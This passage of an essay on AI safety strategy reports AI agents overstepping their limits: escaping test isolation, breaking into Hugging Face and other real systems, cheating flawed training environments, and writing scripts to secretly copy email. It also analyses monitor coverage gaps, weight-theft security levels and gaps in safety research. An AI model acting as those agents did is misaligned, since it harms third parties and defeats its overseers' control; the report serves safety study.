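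Stastny did not think this proved that the models had learned the intended preference, because the training might just have disrupted the hidden behaviour. He expected that training them to refuse in another language would also work quite well, since language models are very sensitive to training on unlikely text. He was also very uncertain which traits would be desirable in a misaligned AI, apart from an absence of spite and sadism.

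The largest model he named had 32 billion parameters, and Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before their paper appeared. Both experiments show that people can implement the training or instructions a fail-safe measure requires. They provide little evidence about whether the measure would survive in an AI that understood it and was trying to remove it. Gloor could fairly reply that nobody has tested the main plan on such an AI either. That makes the two harder to compare, and for now the figures for Δp and Δq are guesses.

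### What the Center works on now

By 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to influence existing AI companies as well as developing its theory. Taylor and Cook (2025) explained in *2025 Plans* that many promising technical measures against s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community. The Center wanted to become known for one line of research that these groups would respect. One subject it considered was how to make AI assistants useful for research on strategy, because it expected companies to invest in AI systems that excel at engineering but thought they were more likely to neglect assistants for conceptual work.

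The Center chose AI personas, the broad characters that models develop in training, and considers malicious ones an especially worrying cause of s-risks. According to its annual review, its researchers helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way becomes malicious in general. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique for steering what a model generalises from its training. In research they had not yet published, they studied whether a model becomes spiteful when it trains on games in which one player can gain only at another's expense.

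OpenAI and Anthropic have both followed up parts of this research, which is a considerable success for a small organisation whose measures only work if companies adopt them. The companies' interest also makes another paper on personas from the Center less valuable, because they now have their own reasons to do such research and far larger teams. The Center plans to hire one to three more researchers for this work in 2026. It is recovering from a year in which its executive director stepped down and its new research director left after a few months.

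The Center's other main project is closer to Gloor's original proposal. It has begun drafting policies that would make powerful AIs more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and in 2026 it intends to turn them into practical requests to AI companies. It is also studying when such requests might backfire. Part of its 2026 budget would pay for a researcher to work out which developments would show that it is time to act on either project.

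The Center also has to explain why capable AIs might not adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, given that these leave nobody worse off. If AIs would adopt them anyway, the Center's work would add little. Its researchers have been studying this question. One possible reason is that an AI would think of the idea too late, because an agent has to convince others of its surrogate goal before the threats begin.

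## Securing AI systems: work for specialists or for industry?

Nobody can yet test Gloor's fail-safe measures on the kind of AI he had in mind. The advice the Singularity Institute received in 2013, to leave computer security to academia and industry, is easier to check because AI companies have since had a great deal to protect, and some of their failures are public.

Whether the advice was right depends on the kind of security work. Cryptographers and security engineers make general tools that protect any kind of data. AI companies also have to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model without restrictions. Now that companies use models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating computers themselves, somebody also has to keep each agent within its authorised scope, meaning the systems it may access and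 what it may do there. The advice was right about general tools, partly right about theft and, at least until the summer of 2026, wrong about agents.

### Encryption without AI safety researchers

The 2013 commenter cited homomorphic encryption as an example of exotic security work that others were already doing well. A toy version of RSA, an encryption method from 1977, shows how a computer can work on numbers it can't read. The owner encrypts each number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A computer given only 8 and 31 can multiply them to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again keeping the remainder after division by 33. The result is 8, the product of the original 2 and 4.

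RSA lets you multiply encrypted numbers but not add them, and ordinary programs need both. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allowed both without limit. Cryptographers have been making such schemes faster since, and IBM and Microsoft offer free software for them. Their reasons have little to do with AI safety. A hospital, for example, might want a company to analyse its records without reading them. One extra cryptographer at the Singularity Institute would have made very little difference to a field of that size.

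Homomorphic encryption is still far too slow to run a frontier model at a reasonable cost. A more practical technique is confidential computing, in which the processor decrypts data only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. This is much faster, but the user has to trust the chip. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the policy research organisation RAND (2024) reported overwhelming agreement on the technique among its experts. RAND thought that companies could use it to protect weights in the near term, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. The remaining work falls mostly to chip makers and cloud companies, so the commenter's advice still looks sound here.

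### RAND's five security levels

General security tools don't determine how well a company should protect a particular model, or against whom. RAND's study gave the field a common way to discuss these questions. RAND is not a specialist AI safety organisation, but donors funded the study, and Sella Nevo and five colleagues, who wrote it, thanked Christiano and Karnofsky, among others, for their help.

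They interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked for frontier AI companies, six for national security agencies and six in the wider security industry. They sorted attackers into five categories by resources, then listed 38 ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. They included a method if there was evidence that somebody had used it in the real world, if a majority of experts considered it likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases.

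The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, so RAND presents the scores as a rough summary of opinion. RAND put each defensive measure in the lowest security level (SL) at which the corresponding attackers scored above 1, then adjusted these placements in further rounds with the experts.

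| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main requirements | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial products and good habits | No set number |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | The same basics everywhere, with no blind spots | No set number |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying the weights difficult | 2 |
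| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Critical protections in hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use | 8 |

The extra layers help much less if they share a weakness, as a commenter warned in 2013.

RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The public record can't settle this disagreement, because several national security experts said the vast majority of such operations they knew of had never become public.

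The study also explains why outsiders should set security goals. AI companies had promised to match their security to how dangerous their models were, but hadn't specified the measures, so each security team would have to decide for itself what was enough. RAND considered this reasonable when only the company's money is at risk, but a stolen model could hurt other people. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and a security programme would make the theft 10 percentage points less likely. The programme is then worth $100 million to the company and $1.1 billion to society, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend far too little on security.

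RAND limited the study to theft, copying and imitation of weights. It left out source code, training data and customers' misuse of models, though it called these important. It had human attackers in mind. An AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computers steals no weights, so a company could score very well on RAND's scale and still have no defence against such a break-in.

### How far companies had come

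In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few very advanced ones had begun some of SL4. She said no company had stated this publicly. If she was right, most frontier companies could not yet reliably stop a determined criminal group or a disgruntled employee, let alone a state.

Thiergart directs a project that is trying to change this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a collaboration with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, chip suppliers and people who run data centres. According to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, the project aims to protect frontier companies against state attacks by 2028. The task force writes standards, builds prototypes and advises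 companies. It has started with the measures that take longest, because a company can't easily rebuild a data centre after finding that its design is insecure.

The 2013 commenter doubted that the Singularity Institute could recruit cryptographers good enough to advance their field. RAND and the task force avoided this problem by consulting experts who kept their other jobs. They also had less to invent, because the *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from the US Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information, then changes which measures are included and adds some new ones. The catalog is a much larger version of the articles on known security techniques that someone suggested in 2013.

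A security standard doesn't fund the work of meeting it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest level. Government testers have already helped on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have "materially improved the security of our systems". This is a company praising its partners, and it gives no measure of the improvement.

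### What Anthropic did in April 2026

Most of the work of protecting a model has to happen inside the company that owns it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how quickly a company can do this work once it decides to. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began hardening the company's defences, and this took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

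Among other things, the 150 Anthropic engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to weights or customer data, retired old systems and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. If each engineer spent ten weeks on this, the total was about 29 person-years. A specialist organisation with ten engineers would need almost three years to do as much work, and couldn't have changed Anthropic's internal systems from outside. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly says that many of the company's safety goals need people in different departments to coordinate.

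The engineers had been building products, so the extra security work meant that Anthropic released fewer features. If a specialist organisation had somehow done that work for free, the engineers would presumably have gone on building features, and donors would in effect have subsidised Anthropic's product development.

Anthropic made this change before any of the summer's incidents became public, which is some evidence for the 2013 view that industry would look after security once it had something to protect. Anthropic's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, and its staff were running more autonomous agents than its existing controls could handle. These were the company's two main worries, and both threatened it directly. But Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, the tests that show what a model can do, especially those that other organisations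 ran on its behalf.

### Agents at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were involved. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then searched other people's systems for the answers to their test, and compromised Hugging Face's servers and part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

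OpenAI was responsible for every safeguard that mattered here, since it ran the tests, built the isolation and chose what to monitor. The isolation failed because the agents found flaws, some previously unknown, in software that the test environments shared. This failure was hard to foresee in detail, but OpenAI also had working safeguards that it hadn't applied. It monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitor it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that monitor with hindsight, so the older version might have done worse. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product reduced a model's likelihood of attacking infrastructure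 during the same test by a factor of up to 100 or more.

An internal team at OpenAI had also noticed unauthorised communication between agents and some forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI discovered its responsibility partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

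The test itself made things worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. An agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up will try stranger and stranger things, and better isolation alone doesn't remove that pressure. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July.

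### The other breaches

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside organisation's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had none. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic also began moving its engineers to security in April.

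Anthropic's responsibility was less clear than OpenAI's, because the faulty environment belonged to someone else. But Anthropic had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards, and had mostly checked only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. The people who recommended layered defences in 2013 were right about this, although Yudkowsky would not consider any number of layers sufficient.

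The UK AISI had a similar problem in its own testing. On 4 August it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access, had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), a brief tally on a trade news site, reports that the institute found such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. It also counts five known cases, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which agents reached a real organisation's systems from a test.

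Google's Gemini was apparently involved in another case, although Google didn't run the test. In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 agents an impossible task involving the nonprofit Epoch AI and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a report on a Russian technology site, says the agents tried to get confidential information from Epoch's live website. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents went back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

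Some of these agents exploited flaws, while others went through an opening that people had left by mistake. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security company Forescout argues that security professionals have known the underlying problem for decades, which is that the technology enforces a different boundary from the one the rules describe. Industry did know that it should check its boundaries, which is a reasonable defence of the 2013 claim, but it hadn't checked these ones.

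Incentives may explain part of this. OpenAI loses an expensive asset if a thief copies its weights, but much of the immediate harm falls on Hugging Face if OpenAI's agents break in there. However, the agents also gained control of an internal research cluster at OpenAI, so even a company that cared only about itself had good reason to watch them. It seems more likely that nobody had thought a test needed the same protection as a product.

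### How the companies responded

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or a test. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

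Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It added software that blocks apparent escape attempts. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow practices such as confirming that the environment is isolated, stating the limits of the exercise and monitoring it live.

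These measures contain an agent but don't explain why it tried to leave. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, were part of the reason. During a month-long freeze in April, it had found problems in more than 10% of its training environments. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much less badly. An outside group would have struggled to run this experiment, because the experiment required Anthropic's own training environments.

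The result supports Anthropic's account of one cause, though Anthropic doesn't think it was the only one. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, which should help with a repeat of July, but the next failure may be different. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training the model to resist malicious instructions might have been the cause, but was uncertain; if it was, a safeguard against one security problem had contributed to another.

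The companies may also have to pay for harm to outsiders. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing, according to AndreyEx's *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI*. OpenAI says it investigated the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its protections, and a court might reject the allegations. But if companies expect to be liable for what their agents do, they have a stronger reason to buy the protection that RAND thought they would otherwise neglect.

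### Building safeguards, setting standards or finding gaps

A specialist organisation has little to gain from building the safeguards that a company uses every day. It would have to understand systems it can't see, keep up as they change, and persuade the company to install the result. The main exception is equipment that every company needs and none wants to develop alone. For example, RAND recommended work on a hardware device that would let software use a model's weights without being able to copy them freely. A specialist organisation could pay for a first prototype of such a device and leave production to the chip industry. The task force's prototypes fit this pattern.

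Writing standards suits specialists better, because it requires independence and wide consultation more than a large staff. Companies would otherwise write the rules themselves, as Anthropic now does for the organisations that test its models. Its rules look sensible, but a tester that works with three companies could end up with three different sets. A public institute could write one set for all of them, and could include obligations that companies are less likely to impose on themselves.

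A company can adopt a standard without anyone outside knowing how well it complies. Thiergart, for example, had to estimate which levels the companies had reached. A standard also covers only what the people who wrote it thought of. RAND consulted excellent people and still defined the problem as theft, which was reasonable in 2024 but would not have helped anyone foresee what happened two years later.

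Finding gaps may therefore be worth more than improving the safeguards. Suppose a company's monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions in the runs it watches, but half of all dangerous actions happen in runs it doesn't watch. The company then catches 45% of all dangerous actions. If research raises the monitor's success rate to 99%, the total rises only to 49.5%. If somebody points out the unwatched runs and the company extends the existing monitor to them, the total rises to 90%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI was in roughly this position in July.

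Somebody could have looked for this gap without new technology by asking each company where it ran models with reduced safeguards and who was monitoring them. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and announced three breaches a week later, so the evidence was already in its records. An outsider would have needed the company to answer honestly, and might not have thought of the question. Still, asking would have taken very little effort, and it is the sort of easy, useful work that some commenters in 2013 suspected nobody was doing.

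Running the models oneself to look for gaps is much more expensive. The AISI and Trajectory Labs both lost control of agents they were studying, and the open connection behind Anthropic's three breaches was in an outside tester's environment. A small organisation that wants to test the most capable models without their safeguards needs very good security, and it doesn't have 150 product engineers to reassign. Unless it can afford that security, it should probably examine the companies' records and leave the agents on the companies' machines.

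## What companies and universities already study

A specialist organisation that wants to fill gaps in AI safety work has to find out what others are already doing. In 2013, the commenters who advised the Singularity Institute relied on general knowledge for this. Researchers have since tried to measure existing work by counting safety papers, academics in related fields, or grants. They disagree about where the gaps are, mainly because they count different things.

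### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

They included a paper if it dated from between January 2022 and July 2024 and one of the companies had published it on its website or employed its first author. The paper also had to concern what they called safe AI development, which means building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. This excluded research on protecting model weights from theft and on reducing the risks of systems already in use.

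To find the papers, they read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for titles with certain safety terms in them. They then put each paper in the one category that fitted it best. A bug in their code left some relevant papers out of the first version of the study. The corrected version, from 25 September 2024, has 80:

| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Forecast for company research |
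|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | Stays large |
| Interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations | 19 | Stays large |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Stays large |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | Stays large |
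| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gain power | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Honesty | Make a model report what it believes | 3 | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | Replace current methods with ones that are safer from the start | 2 | Stays small |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms | Build models with dangerous traits in order to study them | 1 | Stays small |
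| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | Stays small |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 | Grows somewhat |

More than 60% of the papers are about human feedback or interpretability. Since companies keep some of their research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of work would benefit a company's reputation, its ability to comply with regulation, and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot follow instructions and stops it from insulting customers or explaining how to commit crimes. But research on power-seeking can make a product worse. An agent that manages a supply chain, for example, has to plan ahead and pursue its objectives persistently, and a company may not want to discourage that.

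Delaney and colleagues left company staff's values out of their analysis of incentives because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research. This may be the weakest point of the analysis, since interpretability is the second largest category even though it brings a company only indirect benefits. In one passage, they attribute 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic (their main count has 19) and suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do. If so, one company's preferences account for much of the category, and an analysis of incentives would not have predicted that.

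They named three gaps that companies seemed unlikely to fill:

- A company that studies model organisms may alarm the public, give regulators evidence for new rules, and make it easier to prove in court that it knew its products could be dangerous.
- When AI systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no company has much reason to prevent it.
- Safety by design takes years, and a company that adopted it would have to give up methods that work well and for which nobody has a ready replacement.

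In *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, Delaney and Guest then urged governments and philanthropists to fill these gaps. The original study is more cautious. It leaves open how promising each kind of research is, and Delaney and colleagues say that nobody should choose what to fund from their count alone. They give the example of safety evaluations, which companies have good reasons to develop but also a reason to make easy to pass. Outside work on evaluations is therefore valuable however much the companies do themselves.

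### What a paper count misses

Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the study on LessWrong in the post *IAPS*, and called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work that nobody wrote up as a paper. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at DeepMind, said the data missed about half of the company's work in that field. He listed three papers, two blog posts, and two more papers that would count under a broad definition.

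Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of the missing papers because DeepMind's website didn't link to them and their titles lacked the search terms. He didn't add them, because correcting the list for only one company would have made the comparison unfair to the others. The blog posts were a different problem, since he had counted some short research updates from Anthropic because its website listed them as papers, while DeepMind had published similar work as posts.

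Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24% of the total to 30%, but it would still rank second. The study is therefore fairly reliable about which categories are large, but much less reliable about which are empty. If the search had a 50% chance of finding any given paper, it would have a one in eight chance of missing every paper in a category of three.

Multi-agent safety is a similar case. Delaney and colleagues point out that DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interacting agents, and had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how well agents cooperate. The title of the second version, "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of their search terms. Assigning each paper to only one category also makes small categories look smaller. Their discussion of power-seeking includes an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, but they say this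 overlaps with model organisms, a category that had only one paper.

Secrecy affects some subjects more than others. Publishing a defence against attacks on a model can help the attackers, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more work on robustness than they publish. If companies published all their interpretability research but only a quarter of their robustness research, the true totals would be 19 papers on interpretability and 40 on robustness, making robustness the largest category. An outsider would see only 10 of the robustness papers and might spend a year rediscovering what is in the other 30.

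One reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked why control wasn't on the list of gaps, since there were no papers on it and companies had little to gain from it. The study's answer is that control doesn't conflict with a company's interests, so companies might take it up if outsiders showed that it worked. This is weak support for a forecast, because companies could have no objection to control and still have no reason to work on it.

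### Research on AI in everyday use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much broader sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford, MIT and Berkeley. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

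When a paper had authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit in proportion to the number of authors from each. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper and half the citations. By this count, the six universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI and the five companies published 1,527. About 12% of the universities' papers (roughly 430) and 16% of the companies' (roughly 240) were on safety and reliability. The universities therefore published far more safety papers in total, although Google DeepMind published more than any single university.

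Citations give the opposite impression. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, and university papers 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. But a few famous papers can dominate such totals. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total from about 17,700 to about 30,700. Researchers also cite training methods because they make models more useful, so citation counts are a poor measure of how much a method improved safety.

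Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about what happens after a company releases a model. They searched titles and abstracts for terms about medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few other subjects where mistakes or manipulation can do serious harm. They found the equivalent of 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's research on generative AI. Only 6 company papers studied how AI influences people's behaviour, and no paper in either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Companies had also largely left research on bias to universities.

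These percentages would be low even for a company that took deployment very seriously, because most research on generative AI isn't about safety. The search was also narrow. It counted a paper as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, so it would have missed one that mentioned only doctors and patients. The comparison between companies and universities is more convincing, because the same search terms applied to both. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers overall, but more than six times as many on misinformation.

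Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk that they think has drawn attention away from present harms. Delaney and colleagues worry that companies do too little of the speculative work needed to address existential risk. Both complaints can be justified, because companies concentrate on training and testing models before release, which leaves out the problems of both distant future systems and today's customers.

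A small group can train a model organism from a model that anyone can download, but it can't find out what a chatbot does to millions of users unless the company shares its records. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics get limited samples of these records, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators be able to demand the rest. They would also protect companies that share data, and researchers who study them, from some legal claims. Without access to these records, hiring another researcher to study harms that appear after release will probably achieve little, even if few people work on them. An organisation that cares about these harms might do better to campaign for access first.

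Paper counts may also become less useful over time. Strauss and colleagues saw some decline in published research between 2023 and 2024, particularly at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons. If a company publishes a shrinking share of its research, the gaps in that research will seem to widen even where its private work is growing.

### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

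Neither study counted the many academics who don't think of their work as AI safety. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that specialists had overlooked these people when they described their own field as tiny. Work on making systems reliable or transparent can help to align advanced AI even if its authors have never considered the problem. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and proposed a formula for the relevant share of their work:

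SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that works on the short-term safety of existing systems. CS is the part of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the part of short-term safety research that also helps with the long-term problem of controlling very advanced AI. Both terms contain SL because Leech assumed that ordinary research helps with the long-term problem only through short-term safety.

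To see how this works, take some invented values. If C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 5% and SL is 10%, then

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.009

With 84,000 academics, 0.9% is equivalent to 756 people. Leech conservatively assumed that such work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 756 to the equivalent of about 151 specialists. An annual review he cites covered about 110 AI researchers who published specialist safety work in 2019, so the academics would be contributing more than all of them combined.

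The result depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the academics are equivalent to only 15 specialists. An easier question is how high SR must be for the academics to match the 110 specialists. With an 80% discount, SR must be between 0.5% and 0.7%, which seems plausible for a field that includes robustness and transparency. But one commenter wouldn't have been too surprised if researchers who don't have the long-term problem in mind did 98% less useful work. With that discount and 84,000 academics, SR would have to be about 6.5%.

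Another commenter directly estimated that specialists did about 70% of the work, weighted by its value. If the 110 specialists did 70% of it, the 756 academics did the equivalent of 47 specialists' work, which implies a discount of about 94%. The commenter thought that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will seldom solve its core problems.

Leech tried to check his model against actual results. He named nine useful ideas from academia over roughly two decades, including methods for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour and for training a model on inputs designed to fool it. But he thought two pieces of specialist work from 2019 alone were more important than any of these. The commenter who gave the 70% estimate pointed out that this fitted badly with his claim about academics' productivity. Leech replied that he had listed only examples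 he happened to know.

A field's name can also be a poor guide to its relevance. One reader, who was testing AI models in hospital radiology clinics, described rapid growth in academic work on explaining what models do. He believed that over 90% of it was of very little value for understanding how models work, because most of the methods aim to increase users' trust. Anyone who counted all these papers as transparency research would greatly overestimate the academic contribution. He also said that companies everywhere were struggling to make models reliable on unfamiliar data and had strong commercial reasons to succeed. He concluded that specialists were spending too much on problems of this kind.

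Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that academics contribute, but noted that nearly every cause benefits from work in neighbouring fields. If AI safety benefits no more than other causes, its rank among them stays the same. Leech later replied that the absolute amount of outside work still matters, because people who work on safety need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. That seems right for an organisation that has already chosen AI safety and only has to decide which part to work on.

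A safety organisation would also need to know whether the parts of the problem can replace one another. One commenter observed that if two methods of supervising AI are substitutes, neglecting one does little harm. But if safe AI requires both good goals and reliable behaviour on new inputs, neglecting either is dangerous. Suppose the chance of success is 60% for goals and 10% for reliability, so the chance of achieving both is 6%. Raising the chance for goals by ten percentage points increases the total to 7%, while raising the chance for reliability by the same amount increases it to 12%. A large academic contribution to one part can therefore make the neglected part more valuable to work on.

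### Specialists to pose problems, universities to solve them

If universities have most of the researchers, specialist organisations might do more good by giving them better questions. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the EA Forum, argues for turning AI safety into an academic field. It concedes that universities are slow and bureaucratic, but presents them as the best source of expertise, mentors and public credibility. It suggests that vague problems may be keeping excellent researchers away, and that specialists should define smaller problems precisely enough for these researchers to start work.

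A reader restated this in terms of comparative advantage, with specialists stating problems and making grants while academics solve problems that are already well defined. He gave the example of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures with an annual contest, which gave image recognition researchers a shared problem to solve. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the contest by a wide margin and helped to start the boom in deep learning. He thought specialists should create a similar shared problem for alignment and leave others to solve it.

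One of several objections in the comments is that academics may not have the advantage in solving well-defined problems. A commenter said that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, had been well defined for at least two years, but researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The reply was that academics had developed two of the best-known methods in interpretability as a whole, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. Each side chose a definition of the field, one narrow and one broad, that favoured its answer.

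Others objected that academics who have to publish will prefer questions about current systems that yield results fairly quickly, and may work on an easy substitute for the real problem. One commenter guessed that academia could solve alignment in 100 years, but that the world needed a solution in 10. Another agreed that graduate students get better mentoring at universities than in nonprofits, but expected them to work mostly on irrelevant problems while at university.

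The more basic difficulty is that somebody has to find the precise problems. One commenter said that nobody wants the field to lack agreed methods, but wishing for them doesn't produce any. Yudkowsky guessed that stating the Löbian obstacle was half the work of solving it. If that is typical, the proposal gives specialists the more unusual half of the work, which is stating the problems.

The Löbian obstacle attracted mathematicians but may not matter for building safe AI. A badly chosen problem can waste far more effort when a hundred academics work on it than when three specialists do. Before publishing a set of problems, an organisation should therefore ask what AI developers would do differently if each one were solved.

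Some of this division of labour now exists. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute invited complexity theorists and game theorists to work on alignment, offering them both problems and money. An organisation that funds academics directly has to be careful about what it pays for. One commenter expected that a university would happily accept money for a professorship in AI safety and spend it on whatever its professors were already doing. He was more optimistic about funding a specific project under a chosen professor.

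Specialists who like to work in an academic style will face more competition if this succeeds. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, gives a possible reason not to do a doctorate, which is that academic research on safety will be less neglected. It also suggests turning the best ideas from specialists' online forums into papers, because academics mostly don't read forums. That would take little time, and few people outside the specialist organisations know those ideas well enough to do it.

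### People and money

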